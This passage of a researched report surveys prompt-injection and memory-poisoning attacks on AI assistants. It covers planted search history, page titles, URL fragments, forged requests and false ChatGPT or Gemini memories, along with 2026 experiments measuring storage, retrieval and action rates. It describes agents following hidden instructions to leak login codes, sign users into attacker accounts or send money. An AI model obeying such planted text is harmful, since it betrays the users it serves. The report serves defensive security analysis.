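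The demonstration is much weaker evidence of how often the attack would have worked. The researchers don't report the number of attempts or the success rate for any stage. "Much more reliable" could mean that flooding raised the rate from 5 percent to 30, or from 50 to 95. They also don't say how many accounts they tried, or how long and varied those accounts' histories were. Success on one test account could be enough to earn a bounty, but it would be weak evidence of how the attack would work on an ordinary person with ten years of searches.

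It is also unknown how long a planted search remained effective. The advisory says only that Gemini would act on it during a later conversation, which could be a minute or a month after the visit. Android Central's *Google wants to use your search history to personalize Gemini responses* reported that, in a test before the feature's launch, the personalization mode brought up searches dating back to January 2025. Gemini could therefore use searches from some weeks earlier, at least when they were genuine and relevant to the question. It is unclear whether it would still have followed planted instructions that old, especially if the user had made thousands of searches since.

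Neither Tenable nor Google has reported that criminals used the attack. The press release, as published by KBI.Media, describes what attackers could have done "if exploited before remediation". According to its headline, hackers could have stolen data "from millions", but the release doesn't give the number of people who had turned on the experimental feature, and a victim would have had to visit the attacker's page. The absence of reported victims is only mildly reassuring, because few users read their search logs and most who found an odd entry would have had no reason to connect it with Gemini.

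The researchers tested planted instructions but not planted facts. A complete fix for their attack might not stop planted facts, because these contain no command for a model to ignore.

### Search history as an input since the fix

Google connected Search to Gemini again in January 2026 as part of Personal Intelligence. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* says that Gemini will try to cite or explain the information it used from connected apps, and that users can ask for more detail if it doesn't. According to Google's help page, Gemini can also answer "What did I search for last month?" This gives users a convenient way to check for planted searches, though it relies on the same model that the planted text is meant to mislead.

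Google has said little publicly about whether the new system treats a forced search differently from a real one. Venkatachary's technical paper has one sentence on resistance to prompt injection, and its list of known problems doesn't include records planted by an outsider. Google's help page warns that the search log can contain "data you might not expect," but the warning doesn't mention hostile web pages.

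Google has recently changed some of its settings for purposes other than stopping this attack. Android Authority's *Google is giving you more control over search history and personalization* (2026) reports that Google announced in May 2026 that users could manage saved history and personalized recommendations separately. Turning off the recommendations should reduce the influence of a planted search on Search's own AI answers. TechRadar's *Google is finally letting you keep your Search History*, published on December 1, covers another setting that lets people keep their history without allowing Google to train AI on it. Training is separate from reading the log to answer a question, so this setting does not protect against a planted search.

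Google is giving search history a larger role. Stein (2026) announced in *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours* on November 23, 2026, that users could connect Google Wallet to AI Mode, with Drive and the Gemini app to follow. The update also tailors AI Mode and AI Overviews, the AI summaries in search results, to a person's recent searches, according to *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (Newsroom America, 2026). The 2025 attack could reach a person's saved information and location. An attack that worked on AI Mode today might also reach spending records, though no one has shown that a planted search still works there. Google says AI Mode can read a connected Wallet but can't move money.

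Google also plans to add a "Personalization" icon below tailored answers, which will show the context that AI Mode used. A user could spot a search they never made if the icon lists individual searches. A general description, such as "your recent searches", would help them about as much as the source labels in the 2025 version of Gemini did.

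## Other demonstrated routes into history and memory

Tenable's attack on Gemini depended on a script that made the victim's browser run searches. Other researchers have used the assistant's own browsing, web page titles and addresses, and the function that lets an assistant save memories.

### Pages that the agent visits

An agentic browser has an assistant that can open pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, published in January 2026 by the security company Trail of Bits, describes attacks on several of these browsers. Trail of Bits doesn't name the browsers because their makers declined to take part in coordinated disclosure.

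Trail of Bits sorts the data around such a browser into four trust zones that should stay separate. The chat context holds the conversation and anything the agent has read during it. Third-party servers run the language model. Each website the user interacts with is its own zone, called a "browsing origin", and holds private data. The external network is the rest of the internet, including any page an attacker controls.

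The agent's tools can move data between these zones in four unsafe ways:

- Injection brings untrusted text into the chat context, for example when the agent reads a web page or a PDF.
- "Context in" brings the user's private data into the chat context, such as an email or part of their browsing history.
- "Reverse context in" goes the other way. The agent uses something in the chat context to change the user's own data, by signing them in to a site or adding to their history.
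- "Context out" sends data from the chat to the outside world, through any web request the agent can make.

To steal private data from a website, an attacker needs injection, context in and context out. History poisoning needs only injection, where a stranger's text enters the chat, and reverse context in, where the agent acts on that text by changing the user's records.

Some of the browsers automatically added pages the agent visited to the user's history, or gave the agent a tool for doing so. A hostile page could therefore make the agent fill the history with illegal websites. This would harm the user if an employer or the police looked at the history, even if the assistant never read it. Trail of Bits describes the attack in two sentences and a flowchart. It gives no success rate and doesn't report asking an assistant to use the polluted history afterwards, so the evidence covers only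 the write stage.

Some assistants could carry out the later stages too. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) notes that the assistant in Perplexity's browser can access the browsing history. If a browser's agent can both add to the history and read it, a page could have the agent create a record that the same agent reads weeks later.

Trail of Bits also used injection and "reverse context in" to sign a user in to the wrong account. Its test page contained hidden instructions and a "magic link", a web address that signs in whoever opens it. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link and silently signed them in to the attacker's account. The user might then enter private information there, believing the account was their own. Barth and colleagues found much the same attack on Google in 2008, using a forged request instead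 of an agent.

The silent login diverts the victim's real records and doesn't add false ones. It could in principle do both if the account were for an AI assistant, because the attacker could fill the account's memory in advance and the victim would get answers based on it. Trail of Bits doesn't report trying this.

A user who finds pages added by an agent in the browser's history might not know who opened them. Venkat reports in *Chrome’s AI history search splits your activity from Gemini "Auto Browse"* that a new section of Chrome's history page separates pages the user opened from pages Gemini visited. This simple form of provenance would also protect the assistant, but only if Gemini received the same label when it searched the history.

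### Titles and addresses

A site's owner can hide instructions in a page's title, which the browser stores in its history. The most detailed public test of such a title used a page that was still open. Insinuator's *Vulnerability Disclosure*, published in June 2026 by the security company ERNW, describes an attack on Firefox's web page summarizer.

When a user asked for a summary, Firefox pasted a prompt into a chatbot in the sidebar. The prompt contained the page's title, part of its text and a request to summarize it. Markers showed the model where the title began and ended. The researchers wrote a title that contained a false end marker, so the model took the words after it as instructions from the user. The browser tab showed only the title's first few words, which were about ducks, and the chat window showed only the end of the prompt.

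The researchers ran the attack on Microsoft's Copilot, which had access to a mailbox. The free version could retrieve only the subject, sender and time of an email, but some websites put login codes in the subject line. After the user clicked the summary button, Copilot found a login code from Booking.com and sent it to the researchers' server in a web address.

Insinuator argues that chatbot makers treat web pages and emails as possibly hostile but trust the user's prompt. Firefox put a stranger's words into that prompt. Similarly, Google's search log recorded forced searches as the user's own.

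Mozilla, which makes Firefox, responded by limiting the length of the title in the prompt. Insinuator thinks this makes a successful attack very unlikely, although outside text still enters the user's prompt. The researchers couldn't repeat the Copilot test because of an unrelated fault in the summary feature. A length limit may also offer less protection when an assistant reads many history entries together. In the attack on Gemini, researchers got around a limit by splitting their instructions across several searches.

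Firefox's newer assistant, Smart Window, reads stored page titles. According to Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice*, when a user asks about past browsing, the assistant may search the titles and addresses in the history, open relevant pages in the background and add their contents to the prompt. A site owner can therefore change a page after the visit and have the assistant read the new version. Chrome's AI history search has the opposite weakness, because it keeps the version from the time of the visit. Mozilla's *Is Smart Window safe and private* lists shorter tab titles among its protections against prompt injection.

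Smart Window also turns browsing history into memories, such as "Prefers vegan recipes and cuisine". Mozilla's *Memories in Smart Window* explains that the first batch can draw on up to 60 days of browsing or 3,000 items, whichever limit comes first. After that, visits to 30 new pages can trigger an update. A page that forced a few dozen visits on one subject might therefore add a false preference to the user's memories, though none of these sources reports testing this. Mozilla has filters against memories about health, finance and legal matters. Users can see which memories contributed to an answer, but clearing the history doesn't remove a false one, so they have to delete it separately.

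SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on "HashJack", a technique from the security company Cato Networks that hides instructions after the "#" in a web address. The browser doesn't send that part to the website, so an attacker can use a link to a legitimate site. Comet, Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome could read the hidden text when the user asked about the page. A browser's history normally keeps the full address, including the part after "#", but Cato's technique targets a page the user has open.

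Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, tested its Chrome extension in 2025 against attacks designed for browsers, including text hidden in web addresses and tab titles. New protections reduced the success rate of a set of four attack types from 35.7 percent to zero. This is encouraging, but the set was small, and Anthropic said it still wanted to test a wider range of attacks. The test also covered only what the agent encountered while browsing, and an old title retrieved from the history might reach the model with different labels or none.

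The security company Zenity came closest to testing the stored history itself. In August 2026, its researchers presented attacks on Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge at the Black Hat security conference. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that they also presented "HistoryFixing", an attack that uses a 16-year-old browser trick to plant made-up entries in the browsing history. The assistant later reads these entries and treats them as facts about the user.

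If that account is right, HistoryFixing got false records through all three stages using the browser's own history. Notebookcheck's few sentences on it don't explain the trick, name the browsers on which it worked, or say what the victim had to do. Some companies patched some of the issues in Zenity's wider findings and others described the behavior as intended, but Notebookcheck doesn't say how anyone responded to HistoryFixing. Notebookcheck also says the entries remain until someone clears the history by hand, which can be true only of a browser that doesn't delete old history automatically.

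### False memories in ChatGPT and Gemini

Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, showed in 2024 that outside material could make ChatGPT save false memories about a user. His May post, *ChatGPT*, tests a Google Drive document the user refers to in a chat, an image they upload, and a web page ChatGPT reads for them.

The document worked without much difficulty. It listed statements to remember, and ChatGPT saved each as a separate memory. Rehberger could create dozens of false memories at once or delete all the real ones. ChatGPT showed the notice "Memory updated", which the user could click to see what had changed.

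ChatGPT at first refused to save anything when it read the same kind of instruction on a web page. Rehberger got around this by having the page ask for a picture and a memory together, which worked at least two or three times. He also tried instructions meant to take effect after a later message from the user, but these worked only occasionally. So in 2024, attacks through a web page were less reliable than attacks through a hostile document that the attacker got the victim to use.

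Once ChatGPT had saved a false memory, the attacker no longer had to guess what the user would ask about, because ChatGPT added its saved memories to the model's input in each new conversation. A false memory therefore passed the retrieval stage far more easily than one search among thousands would.

Rehberger then used a memory to steal data. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, from September 2024, describes a web page that made ChatGPT for Mac save a memory instructing it to load an invisible image from his server. The image's address included whatever the user had typed and ChatGPT's reply. Each time the app requested the image, it sent that text to the server, including in later conversations.

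OpenAI received a report about leaks through images in April 2023. That December it added a check on image addresses, but only in the web version of ChatGPT. It closed Rehberger's May 2024 report on false memories as a "model safety issue" rather than a security concern. He sent a complete demonstration in June, and OpenAI fixed the leak in the Mac app in September. The fix removed the attacker's way of getting data out, but web pages and documents could still write to ChatGPT's memory.

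OpenAI later had a separate model, SearchGPT, read web pages for ChatGPT. SearchGPT couldn't read the user's memories, so instructions on a page should have done less harm. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes a way around this. Instructions on a page told SearchGPT to include further instructions in its answer, and ChatGPT followed them when it read that answer. This let the researchers plant memories and extract existing ones. An attacker could put such instructions in a comment on someone else's news site or blog, then wait for a user to ask for a summary of the page. Tenable reported the flaw on December 30, 2024. Its advisory lists no fix, and the last entry, from March 2025, is an unanswered request for an update.

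Google had defended Gemini against this sort of attack by generally preventing it from using sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while it handled untrusted text. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, from early 2025, shows how to get around this defense by making an injected instruction wait for the user's next message.

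Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein to Gemini and asked for a summary. Instructions hidden in the document made Gemini add a condition to the summary that it should save certain facts about the user if they answered "yes", "sure" or "no". The summary ended by asking whether the user wanted to learn more about Einstein. When Rehberger typed "yes", Gemini treated this as a request to save the facts. It recorded that he was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat, and gave the false age when he asked how old he was.

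Google judged the risk to have low likelihood and low impact. The low likelihood rating is understandable, because the victim had to upload a hostile document, reply to the summary, and overlook both the strange condition in it and a notice that Gemini had saved something. The low impact rating is harder to defend, since a false memory can influence many later answers. According to Techzine, Google had dealt with an earlier attack of this kind by restricting the links Gemini could display. It took no further steps against delayed instructions because attackers no longer had a known way to get data out.

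A hostile document can reach an assistant without the user uploading it. Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on Gemini's assistants using calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. They covered five types of threat, including permanent memory poisoning.

A false memory can also move from one product to another. Zenity Labs' *Exploring the Risks of ChatGPT’s Atlas Browser* describes a test in which researchers planted a memory in ordinary ChatGPT, then asked a harmless question in Atlas, and the memory affected the answer. Zenity Labs doesn't say how it planted the memory, so the test is evidence only about retrieval and use. It still shows that keeping Atlas's browser memories separate gave limited protection, because Atlas also read ChatGPT's general memories.

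Smart Window avoids part of this problem. A user can't ask it to save a particular memory, so an attacker has no such command to plant in a document. The attacker would have to influence the browsing or chats from which Smart Window infers memories.

### A forged request to ChatGPT

The attacks on memory described so far all required the assistant to read hostile text. On October 27, 2025, the browser security company LayerX announced that a web page could write to ChatGPT's memory using cross-site request forgery, the method Lenssen had used on Google's search history 20 years earlier. The victim had to be signed in to ChatGPT and click a link to the attacker's page. The page then sent a forged request that added hidden instructions to the memory.

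The instructions could be planted without the user starting a conversation with ChatGPT. ChatGPT would read them when the user later started one. The memory was tied to the account, so it applied on every device and browser where the user was signed in. LayerX considered Atlas users especially exposed because the browser signed them in to ChatGPT by default.

In LayerX's example, the user asked ChatGPT to write a program, and ChatGPT added a command to fetch code from the attacker's server. ChatGPT's reply included a warning, but LayerX thought it was easy to miss among the rest of the text. LayerX says the attack can "execute remote code", but in this example the user still had to download and run the dangerous code ChatGPT wrote.

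LayerX withheld the technical details, so outsiders can't tell which request it forged or why ChatGPT's protections failed. It doesn't report a success rate or a fix, but it does report that Atlas stopped only 6 of 103 malicious web pages, while Chrome stopped 47 percent and Edge 53 percent. Those figures indicate how likely a user is to reach a hostile page, but they don't measure how often such a page could change the memory.

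Microsoft (2026) found "Summarize with AI" buttons on public websites that open an assistant with a prefilled instruction to remember something, so a forged request isn't always necessary.

### Forcepoint's travel assistant

*Beyond Prompt Injection*, by Faizan of the security company Forcepoint, describes how a company's travel assistant might acquire a false memory. Forcepoint published the scenario in August 2026. An employee asks about travel disruption, and the assistant reads an attacker's page about bad weather. Hidden text on the page names a fake company as the official provider for emergency bookings and tells the assistant always to recommend it. The assistant saves this to memory. When the employee's flight is canceled a month later, the assistant sends them to the fake company.

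The scenario combines a planted claim with a planted instruction. If a filter removed the instruction to recommend the company, the claim that it was the official provider could still lead the assistant to suggest it.

Forcepoint didn't test this attack on an AI product. Faizan calls it a concept and illustrates it with a short program that contains no language model. The program saves text that follows certain fixed phrases, one of which is the opening of the planted sentence. It then retrieves the saved text if a question contains a word such as "travel" or "support". The attack succeeds because the programmer wrote rules that make it succeed, and the program doesn't actually wait a month between saving the text and using it.

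Press reports gave the scenario more weight than that. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* presented it as a finding that poisoned pages can plant false information that agents repeat months later. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* added that researchers had already demonstrated memory poisoning on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Forcepoint's program, however, tested none of these assistants. Rehberger's attacks are better evidence that a real assistant might save such a claim.

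### How the routes compare

Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT is the best documented of these, because it shows a real product saving a false record and using it in a new conversation. There is less evidence for attacks on the browser's own history. Trail of Bits covers only writing to the history, not its later use, and the public description of HistoryFixing leaves out most of the method.

| Route | What the user does | Store changed | Could the user see it? | Tested on a product? |
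|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent visits pages | Has the agent read hostile text | Browsing history | Yes, in the history list | Yes, unnamed browsers |
| HistoryFixing | Not reported | Browsing history | Yes, in the history list | Reported, browser not specified |
| Hostile page title | Asks for a summary | None | Mostly hidden | Yes, Firefox with Copilot |
| Document, image or page read by ChatGPT | Has ChatGPT read it | ChatGPT memory | Yes, a notice appeared | Yes |
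| Web comment read by SearchGPT | Asks for a summary | ChatGPT memory | Not reported | Yes |
| Document read by Gemini | Uploads it and replies | Gemini memory | Yes, a notice appeared | Yes |
| Forged request | Clicks a link while signed in | ChatGPT memory | Probably, in saved memories | Yes, details withheld |
| Travel assistant | Asks about travel | Simulated memory | Not tested | No |

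## Controlled experiments on false memories in agents

Rehberger's test, in which Gemini saved a false age and later repeated it, shows that such an attack can work but not how often it does. To measure that, researchers have to run the same attack hundreds of times on an assistant whose memory they can inspect and count how often the assistant stores the false record, fetches it later and acts on it. Several teams published such experiments in 2026, but they planted the false records in assistant memory or in an agent's log of its own work, not in a person's browsing history.

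### How the stage rates combine

Here is an invented example. A hotel-review site contains text meant to make assistants remember that the user always flies with a certain airline. A thousand people ask their assistants to summarize the page, and 600 of the assistants store the false memory. When those 600 people later ask about flights, 300 of the assistants fetch it. Of these, 120 recommend the airline because of it. The stage rates are 60, 50 and 40 percent, and the attack works on 12 percent of the people:

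0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.12

Each stage succeeds three to five times as often as the whole attack. Perfecting one stage would give the attacker only a limited gain. Even if every assistant stored the memory, the overall success rate would rise only to 20 percent.

The denominator also matters. If the researchers reported the 300 fetched memories as a share of all 1,000 people, the resulting 30 percent would already include the 400 failures to store. Multiplying it by the 60 percent storage rate would count those failures twice and give a total of about 7 percent.

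Published studies measure attack success differently, sometimes under the same label. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) defines "AUR" as the share of cases in which the assistant acted on a false memory it had already fetched. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of all attempts that got through every stage. An AUR of 70 percent is a serious problem under the second definition, but it could be nearly harmless under the first if assistants hardly ever stored the memory.

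### Three experiments with outside content

Three experiments followed false memories through all the stages. In each, the attacker could supply text for the assistant to read but couldn't see or edit its memory.

*Hidden in Memory*, published in May 2026, studies an attack in which the user gives an assistant a document, web page or code repository containing the attacker's text. The text is meant to make the assistant save a false memory about the user, which may affect a later conversation. The researchers tested 700 pairings of a document with a false memory on six models. In 500 pairings, the memory was meant to influence conversation, for example through a made-up brand preference. In the other 200, it was meant to influence actions, for example by making an agent upload files to an outside server.

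The attacker needed only one reusable template. The researchers developed it by having one model propose versions and criticize those that failed, while a second model stood in for the victim. They also reworded the false memories to resemble questions the user might later ask, so a memory search would be more likely to find them.

Zang and colleagues published a method called PipePoison in September 2026. The attacker also practices on a stand-in system, but measures all three stages on every attempt and revises the text to fix the weakest one. The researchers tested the method on 300 tasks and 12 kinds of agent, combining three agent frameworks with four memory systems. Most tests used GPT-5.4. Each victim's memory held 1,000 genuine items, including the correct answers to the test questions. In the main test, the stand-in used the same software and models as the victim's system but had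 different memories.

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, studied how a single attack affects an agent's later tasks. Their benchmark, released in November, contains 155 trajectories, which are sequences of 3 to 60 tasks such as arranging a meeting or paying a bill. The only context the agent carries into each new task is what its memory system retrieves from earlier ones. The attacker adds text once, usually during the first task, to something a tool returns, such as an email. The text is meant to make the agent do one particular thing in later tasks, such as send $10 to an account or recommend a certain hotel. The main tests used GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems.

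### Whether the assistant stores the record

Pulipaka and colleagues tested two designs. In one, the model that talks to the user also decides what to save. In the other, a separate program called a memory manager reads the conversation and decides. The table shows how often each design stored the false memory.

| Model | Conversation memory, model saves | Conversation memory, manager saves | Action memory, model saves | Action memory, manager saves |
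|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

(The paper's appendix gives 82.2 percent for DeepSeek's first figure, without explaining the difference.)

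A separate manager lowers the rate because, for the attack to succeed, the assistant must include the false claim in its reply and the manager must then select it for saving.

The wording of the attack strongly affected how often the models stored the false memory. GPT-5.5 stored it 99.8 percent of the time when the researchers used the optimized text, but only 4.2 percent of the time when they used an older method, a fake user review. DeepSeek stored the fake-review version 79 percent of the time. A low storage rate against one attack text is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is safe.

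Claude was the most resistant and the most likely to warn the user. It openly refused in 42 percent of the cases where it saved no conversation memory, and in 61 percent of those where it saved no action memory. GPT-5.4 openly refused in about 3 percent of each. It usually answered the user's question and ignored the attack, so the user never learned that the document contained one.

These rates reflect the whole assistant, including how it displays documents and its maker's instructions about saving memories. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers put it in a setup modeled on Claude's or Gemini's. The researchers list as a limitation that they couldn't fully observe the commercial products and relied partly on leaked or reconstructed instructions.

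The researchers also tried the attack on the companies' own websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These results confirm that the attack could reach real products, but the researchers had picked these cases from attacks that had already succeeded, so Claude's 96 percent is compatible with the much lower rates in the table.

PipePoison stored its false memory in 76.1 percent of attempts on average, counting only memories that preserved the attacker's aim. Yang and colleagues found higher rates, above 95 percent for four of the five memory systems they tested, but they counted any surviving fragment of the attack as a success. The fifth system, Mem0, extracts individual facts from a session and discards the rest. It kept some trace of the attack 61 percent of the time, or 77 percent after the researchers optimized the text.

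The attack can also be less effective when it appears among other material. When Zang and colleagues increased the number of items a tool returned from one to ten, the storage rate fell from 75–83 percent to 52–61 percent. An assistant that reads a page of search results may therefore be harder to poison than one that reads a single hostile page.

### Whether the record comes back

Agents were much more likely to retrieve a false memory when the user asked about the same subject. In *Hidden in Memory*, a model that selected relevant memories retrieved the false one for 90 to 98 percent of related requests and 3 to 18 percent of unrelated ones.

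Retrieval by similarity of meaning was less selective. The researchers mixed each false memory with 40 to 60 others and had the system fetch a fixed number. When the questions were unrelated, the system retrieved the false conversation memories 3 to 6 percent of the time if it fetched five memories, and 34 to 44 percent of the time if it fetched 15. It retrieved false memories about an agent's actions at least 98 percent of the time in both cases. The researchers think this is because such memories resemble almost any request to an agent. Some assistants skip retrieval and load every memory into every conversation, as ChatGPT did in Rehberger's tests.

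Zang and colleagues found that filling an attack's text with words the user is likely to use later, which is meant to improve retrieval, can make the assistant less likely to save the text. Across four earlier attacks, including the one from *Hidden in Memory*, this rewriting lowered the storage rate from 59.4 to 47.3 percent because the extra words weakened the message that the assistant had to save. The memory system also lost some of the added words when it rewrote the text for storage. The attacks' retrieval rate was 93.1 percent when the researchers put the original text straight into memory, but 77.9 percent after the memory system had processed it. Multiplying rates from separate experiments can therefore give the wrong overall success rate, since a change that helps one stage may harm another.

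The number of genuine memories affected PipePoison's success less than the number fetched per question. The attack still succeeded from end to end in 59 to 69 percent of attempts when the victim's memory held 3,000 items. It worked 34 to 39 percent of the time with one fetched memory per question, compared with 67 to 73 percent with five.

In *MemoryDojo*, the result depended heavily on how the memory system fetched what it had stored. Graphiti, which turns each session into a network of people, things and relations, kept some form of the attack text almost every time but fetched it in only about a third of later tasks. In one run that Yang and colleagues examined, Graphiti had stored the text word for word but returned only extracted facts, which left out the instruction. In another run, Memora found a harmless fact, then followed a link to the full session it came from and fetched the attack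 text too.

### Whether the assistant acts on it

In *Hidden in Memory*, the share of fetched conversation memories that changed the assistant's answers to related questions ranged from 42 percent for GPT-5.4 to 85 percent for DeepSeek. The share that changed agent actions ranged from 60 percent for Claude to 89 percent for Gemini. False memories worked best when they looked like useful background, such as a preference or a work requirement, because the assistant could follow them while appearing to do what the user had asked.

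The agents in *MemoryDojo* complied less often. When their memory system fetched the plain attack text, they acted on it in about a quarter of tasks, or 14 percent with Mem0. The table shows the results for optimized text when the agent stayed with one kind of work, such as banking.

| Memory system | Stored | Fetched in later tasks | Acted on when fetched | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected at least once |
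|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 98% | 93% | 47% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti (network of facts) | 100% | 31% | 30% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta (core notes and archive) | 96% | 72% | 64% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 77% | 72% | 29% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora (facts linked to sessions) | 99% | 93% | 32% | 30% | 67% |

The "fetched" column is a percentage of all later tasks, including those in trajectories where the system never stored the text. It already accounts for the storage rate, so multiplying it by the "acted on" column gives the share of tasks affected.

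With other models, the attack text was retrieved far more often than the agent acted on it. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta retrieved the text in every later task, but the agent carried out the attack in 15 percent of them. With GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti retrieved it in 38 percent of tasks, and the agent carried out the attack in 0.3 percent.

In PipePoison, the agent stored the false memory in 76.1 percent of attempts, and the attack succeeded from end to end in 73.4 percent, so most failures happened at storage. The difference from *MemoryDojo* probably comes from what the attackers wanted. Many of PipePoison's false memories answered a question the user later asked, so using the memory looked like doing the task. In *MemoryDojo*, the agent had to do something extra, such as send money, while working on an unrelated request.

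An agent that acts on a false memory may also create more of them, because its memory system records what it did and the new record may repeat the attacker's instruction. With optimized text and A-MEM, in about half of the tasks where the agent retrieved any attack text, it retrieved both the original and a later copy. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching records may make an instruction seem like an established requirement.

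### From one stage to the whole attack

Claude's results in *Hidden in Memory* are a real example of how a stage rate can mislead. For related requests to an agent, the false memory came back 94 percent of the time, and Claude acted on it in 60 percent of those cases. But Claude had stored only 6.5 percent of the false memories to begin with, so the attack as a whole would succeed about 4 percent of the time:

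0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.037

The "60–89%" range for agent actions in the paper's summary applies only after retrieval. The researchers also calculated complete success rates, which ranged across the six models from 41.0 to 73.9 percent for conversation and from 3.0 to 66.0 percent for agent actions when the later request was related to the memory. With unrelated requests, the rates never exceeded 5 percent.

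Zang and colleagues adapted the attack from *Hidden in Memory* to their own 12 agents, where it succeeded 35.7 percent of the time on average. That is below the range *Hidden in Memory* reported for conversation, although the tasks and memory systems were different. The result is some evidence that the attack works beyond the original setup and that its success rate depends on the setup.

PipePoison was less effective on unfamiliar systems, succeeding 58 to 64 percent of the time when both the software and the models differed from those the attacker had practiced on. Practicing toward a stricter target raised the success rate to 91 percent on matching systems but lowered it to 46–58 percent on others, because the text became too specialized.

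However, the attacker in these tests knew a lot about what the user would ask. In one of the paper's examples, the false memory gives a family's holiday budget as $2,200, and the user later asks what budget they and Katherine set for the celebration. A stranger who runs a website would seldom know to expect such a question. Zang and colleagues say that the attack targets an expected subject and won't work on arbitrary questions. The 73.4 percent figure is therefore a better guide to attacks on predictable subjects, such as which stocks to buy, than to attacks on someone's private plans.

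*MemoryDojo* found that the attack succeeded less often when the agent's memory already held other conversations. The researchers loaded an average of 48 ordinary conversations into memory before the attack, then gave the agent several kinds of tasks. The attack affected at most 5.3 percent of later tasks, and none with Letta. But an agent does many tasks, and with Memora the attack still worked at least once in 45 percent of trajectories, which is the more important figure for an attacker who needs only one payment.

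All three teams used language models to judge some of their results. Zang and colleagues compared their judge with three human experts on 800 records and found 93 to 95 percent agreement. Pulipaka and colleagues found 97.5 percent agreement on agent actions but warn that borderline cases of influence on conversation are harder to judge. They tested only one hostile document per session, so an attacker who reached the user repeatedly might do better. Yang and colleagues leave repeated poisoning and a systematic study of defenses to future work.

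### Pages that an agent visits

In *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested an attack closer to history poisoning. Their agents browsed copies of websites and kept a raw record of each task, including the text of every page they saw. The attacker could change only content that ordinary users can post, such as part of a product page. The agent read this content during one task, and the attack took effect during a later task on a different website.

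The attack succeeded in up to 32.5 percent of attempts on GPT-5-mini, 23.4 percent on GPT-5.2 and 19.5 percent on GPT-OSS-120B. Limiting the agent to the site it was working on would not have stopped the attack, because the agent had permission to use the second site by the time it followed the instruction. The success rate rose as much as eightfold when the researchers made browsing frustrating, for example by ignoring some of the agent's clicks, apparently because struggling agents were more likely to try whatever the record suggested.

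The experiment stored a record of the page automatically once the agent saw it, as a browser's history does, with no model choosing what to keep. But the researchers matched the two tasks in advance and put the record of the first directly into the second, so retrieval was certain. The result therefore mostly measures the use stage, and a system that had to find the record among thousands would give a lower overall rate. Zou and colleagues also note that they didn't test memory systems that summarize what they store, which might remove the attack or create new weaknesses.

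### When the attacker edits the stored context

In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker direct access to an agent's stored context. They tested two web agents that ran mainly on GPT-4o. Browser-use decides each step from the user's goal and a record of its past actions, while Agent-E writes a plan and then follows it. The attacker inserted false entries into Browser-use's record or extra steps into Agent-E's plan.

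The researchers tried to make the agents send the user's name, address and date of birth to an outside website during 45 browsing tasks. With defenses against ordinary prompt injection in place, the most effective version of the attack succeeded 63 percent of the time on Browser-use and 46 percent on Agent-E. This version used false steps that led plausibly from the user's request to the theft. If the user wanted a recipe, for example, the steps might be to find a nearby restaurant that served the dish, look up the user's address, and send it to the outside website.

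In a separate test on Agent-E, false steps that fitted the user's topic changed the agent's answers to 94.7 percent of opinion questions but only 18.7 percent of factual questions. The agent even accepted an absurd choice for the most influential technology product. The difference matters for browsing histories because facts planted there would often concern tastes and recommendations, for which the assistant has no correct answer to check against.

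Patlan and colleagues call their attacker restricted because it can't change the user's request or the web pages the agent reads. A web page's owner, by contrast, controls the page but can't open the agent's memory. The researchers also had a language model tailor each injection to what the agent was doing at the time, which a page's owner couldn't normally see.

The researchers argue that direct access is realistic because agents may keep their context in poorly protected files, with outside cloud companies, or where a malicious browser extension can reach it. They cite a publicly accessible database belonging to the AI company DeepSeek that exposed users' chats. Such security breaches happen, but the attack can't begin without one. In effect, the experiment sets the rates for the first two stages, storing and fetching the record, to 100 percent. If a web page could get a record stored 60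 percent of the time and fetched 50 percent of the time, as in the invented example, the 63 percent would fall to 19 percent. Agent-E also discards its plan when the session ends, so that part of the experiment doesn't test a lasting effect.

### How far the results apply to browsing history

Of the results in these experiments, the storage rates are the least likely to apply to browsing history. Most of the attacks had to convince a model to save something to memory, and Claude often refused. A browser records visits automatically, so an attacker who forces a visit only has to meet technical conditions like those Tenable met in the Gemini attack. Text that plants a fact may not need to include an instruction. But search queries and page titles are short, while the attackers in these experiments could use whole sentences to explain what the assistant should do.

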